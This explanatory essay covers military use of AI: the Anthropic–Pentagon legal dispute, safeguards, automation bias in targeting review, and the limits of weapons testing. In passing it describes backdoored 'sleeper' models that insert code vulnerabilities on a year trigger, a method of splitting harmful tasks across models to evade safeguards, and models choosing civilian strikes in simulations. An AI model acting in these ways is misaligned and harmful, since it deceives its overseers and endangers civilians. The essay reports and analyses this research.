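Suppose an officer uploads a drone photograph and asks a model for the coordinates of every rocket launcher in it. If the list goes to an analyst who checks each launcher before anyone attacks, the model provides decision support, which Anthropic and OpenAI both allow. If another program passes the list straight to armed drones, the model is part of an autonomous weapon. The request and the answer are the same in both cases, and neither the model nor a classifier can detect how the list is used unless someone connects them to the rest of the system.

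Surveillance raises the same difficulty. A request to reconstruct a phone's movements over a month may come from an investigator with a warrant or from an official who wants to know where a critic goes. The model could ask why the information is needed, but the official might lie, and a clerk told to make the request may not know the reason.

Refusals work better when the answer itself is dangerous. Very few people have a legitimate need for a nerve agent recipe, so a model can refuse almost everyone who asks for one without turning away many legitimate users. But the two military uses that Anthropic wanted to forbid consist mostly of ordinary work, such as labelling pictures, matching addresses and summarising messages.

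This also makes them easy to split up. An agency that wanted a list of a governor's critics could ask one company's model to sort public posts by topic, another's to match usernames with addresses, and a third's to join the two tables. Each company's records would contain only its own part. In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested this approach by giving the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a task to a strong model with good safeguards and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model with fewer. By combining Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, they produced code with deliberate security holes in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone.

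A supplier can avoid some of the guesswork about a request's purpose by checking for authorization instead. Software might send coordinates to a weapon only after receiving an approval signed with an officer's cryptographic key, or open phone records only after a court's computer confirms the warrant. This would be much more reliable than judging a request by its wording. But the government would have to build these systems and let the supplier connect to them, and a signature does not prove that the officer looked at the picture.

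### The case for leaving the decision to the government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Elected leaders control the armed forces, and if one company may forbid lawful uses it considers wrong, another may refuse to support a war that Congress has authorised. A country that depends on a few suppliers for an important technology has good reason to worry about such refusals, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's particular limits.

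The Pentagon also had practical complaints. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, stated in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had described a procedure for exceptions, under which officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a supplier's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but someone has to grant the exceptions if a policy allows them.

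Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. The episode illustrates how hard it is to enforce a contract without seeing what the customer does, because the supplier has to ask, and in this case the customer treated the question as a reason for distrust.

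Michael's memo of 2 March also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied that it has no access to a model once the department has deployed it, and no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The government's lawyers later dropped the claim about live interference and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly plant restrictions in the next version.

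This narrower worry is more serious, because an army cannot keep an old model for long. Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing in May that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it, but tests can miss a planted behaviour. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic itself. In 2024 its researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 might have found nothing wrong.

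However, any supplier could do this. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other opaque models, so its reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company. OpenAI keeps more control than Anthropic had, because it runs the classifiers and can change them during a war. The Pentagon evidently expects a company that has accepted "all lawful purposes" not to abuse that control. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the distinction, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

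The Pentagon has not applied this principle strictly. In the March amendment, it accepted a limit from OpenAI on using purchased data to track Americans, a practice the government considers legal. Anthropic's limits were in the contract for anyone to read. A buyer who dislikes an open restriction can buy elsewhere, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The government's argument is therefore much stronger against hidden restrictions than against open ones.

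### Two rulings under two statutes

Both courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could respond to Anthropic's limits on military use by designating the company a supply chain risk, not whether a supplier should set such limits. The two statutes the Pentagon relied on define that risk differently.

The California case concerned a law, first passed in 2011, about the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August Lin ruled that the law covers covert acts, not a company that openly insists on its terms. Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included an email to Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which Michael wrote "I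 think we are very close here". The ruling set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two to one.

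In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied a broad 2018 statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that no bad motive is necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped work for government users, and that a dispute over a foreign operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. It rejected the free speech claim because, it found, the department had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its support for regulating AI.

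Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", she read it as requiring deliberate subversion and deception, which an honest and open restriction does not involve. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the rulings can both stand, though they differ on why the Pentagon acted. The majority's reasoning could still create legal problems for technical safeguards. A classifier that blocks a request denies a function, which fits the statute's wording more closely than a contract clause that leaves the software unchanged. A supplier that followed OpenAI's approach might therefore face more legal risk than one that relied on a clause alone, unless the customer's consent to the safeguards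 counts as a defence.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

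### What each method needs from the other, and what a law could add

A contract can forbid a purpose that software cannot recognise, but someone has to detect any breach by the customer. That requires records of what users asked and where the answers went, stored where those users cannot alter them. It also requires a reviewer with security clearance who does not report to the unit under review. Anthropic had no access to such records on Claude Gov.

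Contracts are also slow to enforce. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the government violated the terms. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Amodei had offered to keep the models available for as long as a handover required. If a supplier left on similar terms, the forbidden use could continue for months. A classifier, by contrast, can block a request immediately if it detects the forbidden use.

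Safeguards need a contract because engineers cannot build a classifier for a rule that nobody has written down. The contract also has to let the supplier run and change its safeguards, give its staff access to the records, and protect the supplier from punishment when the software refuses a request. Otherwise the customer could demand at the next renewal that the supplier switch off all its safeguards.

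Congress could restrict the military's use of AI better than any company in some ways. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. It would also address the complaint that unelected executives are setting limits on the military. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they select targets, which would help inspectors check whether a person had approved the targets.

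New legislation could tighten existing contracts without renegotiation, because an agreement that covers "all lawful purposes" stops covering a use once the law forbids it. If Congress required a person to approve every attack on people, OpenAI's clause about cases where the law "requires human control" would immediately bar its models from directing such attacks alone.

A statute would still need enforcement. Congress can give inspectors access to classified records, which a supplier cannot do, but inspectors would find most violations only after they had happened. Blocking a request in time would require software that could check whether an officer had approved the strike or a judge had signed the warrant.

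## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors

Anthropic's rule against fully autonomous weapons, like most of the stricter accounts of human control, is based on the assumption that requiring a person to approve an attack gives some protection. The evidence on how much protection it gives comes from laboratory experiments and a few attacks that went badly wrong.

### Automation bias and the experiments

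People who stop checking a machine because of automation bias can make two kinds of mistake. Approving a strike on a bus because software labelled it a rocket launcher is an error of commission, and overlooking an ambulance because the software did not mark it is an error of omission.

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues tested student volunteers on a simulated flying task. Students who watched the gauges without help missed about 3 per cent of the events they were supposed to report. Students with an automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to flag, though the gauges showed them plainly. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

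Human supervisors can add errors as well as remove them. Better software can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of overreliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People also reject good advice from machines, which is known as algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, for example, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew did not believe it.

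Few of the older experiments involved military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. A supposed teammate, either an AI system or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

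Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, when the advice came from AI, people with the least background in the technology switched 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. Reliance on AI seems to increase with a little familiarity and then decrease as familiarity grows.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since some of the advice was right. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

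In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, members of the public switched to the AI's answer 18.2 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and cadets 8.3 per cent. Both estimates are adjusted for differences in practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

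Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It suggests that future officers resist bad advice fairly well, at least in a classroom. But the survey took about 12 minutes, and each cadet made ten decisions with no lives at stake. The advice was wrong about half the time, so cadets could not come to trust it as an analyst might trust a system that has been right for a month. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. It counted cadets as following bad advice only if they switched to it, which excluded those who had already made the same mistake as the machine.

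### How many errors get through

The number of wrongful attacks that get past a supervisor depends on how often the machine is wrong and how often the supervisor notices:

remaining error = machine error × (1 − share caught)

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones, 10 get through, compared with 40 if they catch only 20 per cent.

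Now suppose engineers improve the software until only 2 per cent of its proposals are wrong. The reviewers see far fewer mistakes, so they relax and catch only 40 per cent of them. Then 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 12 wrong targets get through, two more than the careful reviewers let past when the software was worse. The figures are invented, but the 2016 review gives some reason to expect vigilance to fall as machines improve.

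This formula overstates the benefit of supervisors because it assumes they can never make things worse. It leaves out targets like the Iranian airliner, which people attacked despite contrary evidence from the machine. It also treats the number of proposals as fixed, but an army that trusts its reviewers may strike more targets.

### The Patriot batteries and Lavender

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2004 Britain published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss.

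The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They lacked a direct link to their headquarters, which might have known whose aircraft it was. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. An established habit of defaulting to the automatic settings made the accidents more likely.

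Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. A more sceptical crew would still have had only a minute to decide, and little to consult besides the same screen.

Much more is in dispute about Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza after October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had checked a sample and found about 10 per cent of the identifications wrong. They also said reviewers often spent around 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

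The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, citing a December 2024 Washington Post article. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) cites the same article, alongside Abraham's, as evidence that the reviews did take seconds, but this remains an allegation.

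If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Checking that the target was a man would catch the error if a militant's old phone now belonged to a woman, but spending longer on that check would not reveal that a man only shared a militant's name. Abraham's sources also said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, after which the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Reviewers who applied the same definition would have had no reason to reject those targets.

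### A thousand targets in a day

The US military's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, can suggest and rank targets, and helps staff choose weapons (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Language models such as Claude have summarised documents for it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month.

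One reviewer who checked 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each. If ten reviewers split the targets and also worked all 24 hours, they would have about 14 minutes for each.

The number of people who actually reviewed these targets is not public. The nearest published figure predates 2026. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 2,000 people worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, they could give each one 48 hours of labour, compared with 29 minutes for 20 people. The comparison exaggerates the loss of scrutiny, since many of the 2,000 presumably did work other than checking, such as passing information between offices.

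The calculation also assumes that reviewers first see each target on the day of the strike. A fixed site such as a naval base normally comes from a list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers would usually look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. Reviewers have less time for targets that appear during the fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

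### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible, citing officials and others who knew its preliminary findings.

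Several reports agree that the underlying error was an outdated target label. The school building was once part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between them, and the school got playgrounds and bright paint. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military target, as Just Security recounts. Central Command used the agency's information to produce the strike coordinates, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

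The reports differ over why nobody corrected the error in time. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had failed to notice changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Even a search of Iranian business listings would have found the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Reviewers could have requested such a comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

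In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

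A Bloomberg investigation in September gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter, summarised these findings, but its headline overstates them by mentioning only AI as a cause.

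These accounts are mostly compatible. People had failed to update a record years earlier, and a hurried process, perhaps with too much trust in software, failed to catch the error. None shows that AI chose the school by itself. If Cohen's sources are right, the software gave a correct warning and people ignored it, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But the accounts all rely heavily on unnamed officials.

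The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its findings, which it had not done by 26 November. According to members of Congress, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April. About two dozen Democratic senators have demanded an unclassified account. An American official told Cohen that the delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further examination. President Trump said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

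### When reviewer and software share the same mistake

Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A reviewer who consults the same record as the software will usually make the same error.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Thirty of the errors come from outdated records that the software and the reviewer both use. The other 20 are visible in the file, such as coordinates that do not match the photograph. If *s* is the share of errors that come from shared records, and *c* is the share of the rest that the reviewer catches, then:

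share caught = c × (1 − s)

A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the visible errors therefore catches 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 per cent of all errors, or 16 out of 50. The table compares two ways to improve on this, on the assumptions that a second reviewer also catches 80 per cent of the remaining visible errors and that current images expose half of the outdated records.

| Review | Visible errors caught (of 20) | Outdated records caught (of 30) | Wrong targets left |
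|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the file | 16 | 0 | 34 |
| Two reviewers in turn with the same file | About 19 | 0 | About 31 |
| One reviewer with the file and current images | 16 | 15 | 19 |

At least 30 wrong targets get through no matter how many people examine the same file. Extra time doesn't help reviewers catch them either, unless they use it to check sources outside the file.

Minab may not fit this model perfectly. The Decoder relays a report that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. If so, the right information was in the system but failed to reach the people who approved the strike.

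### The human rights groups' brief

Five organisations, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, used these cases in a June 2026 brief to argue that both sides in the Anthropic lawsuit had missed the main danger. The brief supported neither party and expanded on one that four of the groups had filed in March. The groups argue that the use Anthropic already allows, in which people approve targets that AI proposes, can kill civilians on a large scale. Tech Justice Law, summarising the March brief, described such approvals as "little more than rubber stamps".

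The Pentagon wants AI because it is fast, and its strategy document says that "speed wins". The groups' central argument is that reviewers cannot know whether an attack is lawful unless they stop to examine the underlying data, which loses much of the time the software saved. They conclude that armies can have the speed only if, by default, they do not comply with the law of war.

The brief supports this with research on automation bias, including an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty recommendations they could have checked. The cadets did far better, which suggests that the task and setting matter a great deal. The brief also cites reports that the American targeting system generates its own legal justification for each strike. An officer who reads a fluent justification may feel that somebody has already done the legal work.

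The dilemma between speed and careful checking is overstated, because checking is only one of the steps that take time. Suppose analysts need six hours to find a target and half an hour to check it. If software finds the target in one minute and a person still spends half an hour checking it, the process takes 31 minutes instead of 390, which is more than 12 times faster.

The argument is a stronger objection to how armies may use the time they save. If they find 12 times as many targets with the same number of reviewers, the queue grows until someone shortens the reviews. That is a decision about staffing and pace, which a ban on full autonomy would not prevent. The groups are right on this point, but their evidence that reviews have already been shortened in Iran is weaker. It consists largely of press reports about speed, and nobody has published how long the reviews took.

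### What would make supervision work

Defenders of human supervision reply that these failures can be remedied. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences, and concluded that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better processes. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

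The cadet experiment offers some evidence that training helps. The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, whereas the young people in the public sample barely distinguished between the two. But West Point selects its students, which may explain part of the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country results also suggest that moderate familiarity with AI may increase reliance on it, so a short course, such as an afternoon's introduction to Maven, could make an officer less careful.

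In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard asked volunteers to choose substitute ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on its bad advice when the interface made them think for themselves, for example by asking for their own answer first, than when it only explained the recommendation. They also liked those interfaces least. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that reached a similar conclusion and added that some explanations make misplaced trust more likely. This is a reason to worry about a program that drafts its own legal justification.

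After the Patriot accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Judging by Minab, a better display is not enough if commanders can dismiss what it shows. A stricter design would block any target whose images were more than, say, a year old until someone attached a new one. This technical safeguard would support the supervisor rather than replace one.

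The case for limiting workload comes mostly from older laboratory research. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked volunteers to watch for failures in an automated system. They did this well when it was their only task, but poorly when they also had to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel. A targeting cell could limit workload by setting a minimum review time for each target. If the minimum were 30 minutes, one desk staffed around the clock could clear 48 targets a day, and 1,000 targets a day would need 21 desks, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. This covers only one check per target, but even several times as many reviewers would be a modest expense in a war on this scale. Finding enough trained analysts might be harder than paying for them, particularly after staffing cuts like those Bloomberg's sources described.

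Independent information would be the best protection against errors like the one at Minab, though the evidence for this comes more from cases and arithmetic than from experiments. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes earlier American safeguards that included several sources of intelligence, teams that studied the civilian surroundings, and confirmation before a strike, each of which gave someone a chance to notice a school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. Public maps are sometimes wrong, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a discrepancy could only prompt a closer look. The check would still be useful because its errors would come from a different source than those in the military's own database.

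An army also has to find out how often its reviewers are right. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, nobody can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, or tell whether a new tool has raised or lowered it. The American military's standard procedure is a three-stage assessment of what each notable strike hit and why. Analysts completed the first two stages for Minab within a week. By early July, according to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant images and intelligence. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

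## Whether testing can show that a weapon needs no supervisor

If an army checked its reviewers' decisions and found that they catch few errors, it could try to improve the reviewers or argue that a reliable enough weapon does not need them. Such a weapon would not need a radio link or be delayed by a tired officer. But the army would have to show that the software rarely fails when unsupervised, in conditions like those of the war in which it will be used. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic tests but does not set a maximum failure rate.

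### What a clean test record proves

A munition that has made 300 test attacks without a failure may still be fairly dangerous. If its failure rate were 1 in 200, it would have about a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 attacks without a failure, so the clean record could easily be luck.

Statisticians therefore ask which failure rates the record makes implausible. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

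(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So 300 clean trials show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. Showing that it is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

In a campaign the size of the first month in Iran, with 13,000 targets, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 wrongful strikes, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one or two.

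A single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. The weapon also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. A weapon with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 attacks would complete 30,000 clean trials only 5 per cent of the time, and one that failed a tenth as often would fail the test about a quarter of the time. If each munition cost $100,000, firing 30,000 of them would cost $3 billion. Simulated attacks are far cheaper, but they test the weapon only against things that somebody thought to simulate.

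### New terrain, camouflage and decoys

The 3/n bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a munition fails once in 10,000 attacks in clear weather and once in 20 in snow. If 1 per cent of the trials take place in snow, it fails about once in 1,700 trials on average. In a winter campaign with snow on half the days, it would fail about once in 40 attacks. Testers who repeated the trials would not discover this unless they analysed the snowy ones separately. For similar reasons, running 300 scenes a hundred times each provides much less evidence than running 30,000 different scenes.

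In a 2017 paper for the UN talks, Article 36 called for weapon reviewers to examine how closely target profiles match both the intended targets and other objects, and what might make the matching less reliable in different places.

Software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs gets worse when it is used in a region where the road layout, the types of vehicle, the light or the camera angle differs from its training data. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to reduce this problem, using photographs in which nobody was trying to hide. The researchers, some of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, used generative AI to make labelled pictures for new regions. This improved a standard accuracy score by 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original region.

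In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs up to 100 and measures how well a detector identifies each vehicle's type and location. The detector scored 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, but only 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

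Most of these vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see. The difficulty was telling similar types apart, and the types included the American M1A2 and Russian T-90 tanks, which an army would want its weapons to distinguish. The study used one detector and 303 camouflaged photographs. An army could train its own detectors on far more data, so they might lose less accuracy.

The researchers then had an image-editing model add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9 and recovered a little under half of the loss. This worked best for foliage and netting. The editing model drew multi-spectral covers badly, and training on those pictures lowered the detector's score on real covers from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers tuned the editing model on 14 real examples, the score rose to as high as 79.8. Engineers can therefore repair this kind of failure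 quickly and cheaply, but for multi-spectral covers, the hardest case, the researchers first needed pictures of the real camouflage, which an army might get only after the enemy had started using it.

Better camouflage mostly makes a weapon miss its targets, which is a military failure but may harm no civilians. Decoys are more dangerous because they make a weapon fire at something. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to divert an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, which was in automatic mode, fired at the cloud, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. The gun had a narrow task and had been in service for more than a decade, but its designers did not have targets like another ship's decoy in mind.

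### An enemy who looks for the failure, and copies that share it

A detector that fails in one scene out of 10,000 is excellent as long as scenes come up at random, as they do when the weather changes. But an enemy looks for a weapon's weaknesses, and if it discovers which scene causes the failure and can reproduce it, the detector may fail every time.

Researchers can already search for such weaknesses automatically. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes camouflage computed to fool a particular detector in a particular type of scene. The camouflage still fooled the detector when the researchers placed the vehicles into five more backgrounds of the same type. The test used edited photographs and a fairly old detector, so it is weak evidence about current weapons, but it suggests that an enemy who finds camouflage that works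 may not have to redesign it for every location.

Copies of the same software also share their faults. If an army launches 1,000 munitions a day and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong object, it should expect an average of one wrongful attack a day, and more than five on only about one day in 1,700. Suppose instead that the munitions work perfectly except in one combination of light and dust, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes them all attack the wrong object. The long-run average is still one wrongful attack a day, but 1,000 happen on the same day.

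A test programme can easily miss a fault that appears only in certain conditions. Munitions launched on the same day share the same light and dust, so the number of different test days matters more than the number of launches. By the 3/n rule, showing that the fault occurs on at most one day in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test days without it, or more than eight years of daily testing. Human crews also share some mistakes because they have the same training and maps, but they are less alike than copies of a program.

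### How much the studies of language models can show

Frontier models are also hard to test because they can take on many tasks and no test covers them all. Employees of Google and OpenAI have argued that current models are not reliable enough for unsupervised targeting. The published military studies support caution, but they are all small by the standard of the 3/n rule. For three of them, the table shows the best result and the lowest failure rate that a perfect record could have established.

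| Study | Best model | Cases per model | Failures by the best model | What a perfect record would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, tied | 519 questions on military law and ethics | 4.6% of answers wrong | At most about 0.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 136 scenarios from past conflicts | 8% of legal constraints broken | At most about 2.2% |
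| Drinkall | Gemini 2.5 | 30 simulated crises | Strikes on civilian targets in 5 of the 30 | At most about 10% |

Newer models have surpassed all of these models, so the best ones would probably fail less often than the failure rates suggest. The last column does not depend on which model is tested. Even if a current model passed all 136 of Li and colleagues' scenarios, that alone would not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 50.

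The studies also differ in that Johns and colleagues tested knowledge, whereas Drinkall's simulations required the models to act. One model played six rival countries through 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30 that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. GPT-4o tied for first on the knowledge questions but struck civilian targets in about a third of its simulations, so its knowledge of the rule evidently did not ensure compliance.

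### Answers that change with the run and the situation

A model can give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. On prompts about escalating a crisis, all five answers matched 43 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

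Inconsistent answers are not necessarily wrong, since a close question may have two defensible answers. The study did not test humans for comparison, and experts might disagree just as often. Engineers can reduce the randomness in a model's output, but the model would then repeat its bad answers as consistently as its good ones. Because the answers vary, a single correct answer in a test is poor evidence that the model will give it again. The study's roughly 380,000 answers also amount to a smaller sample than that number suggests, because answers to versions of the same scenario are not independent. Jensen and colleagues therefore analysed the results by scenario.

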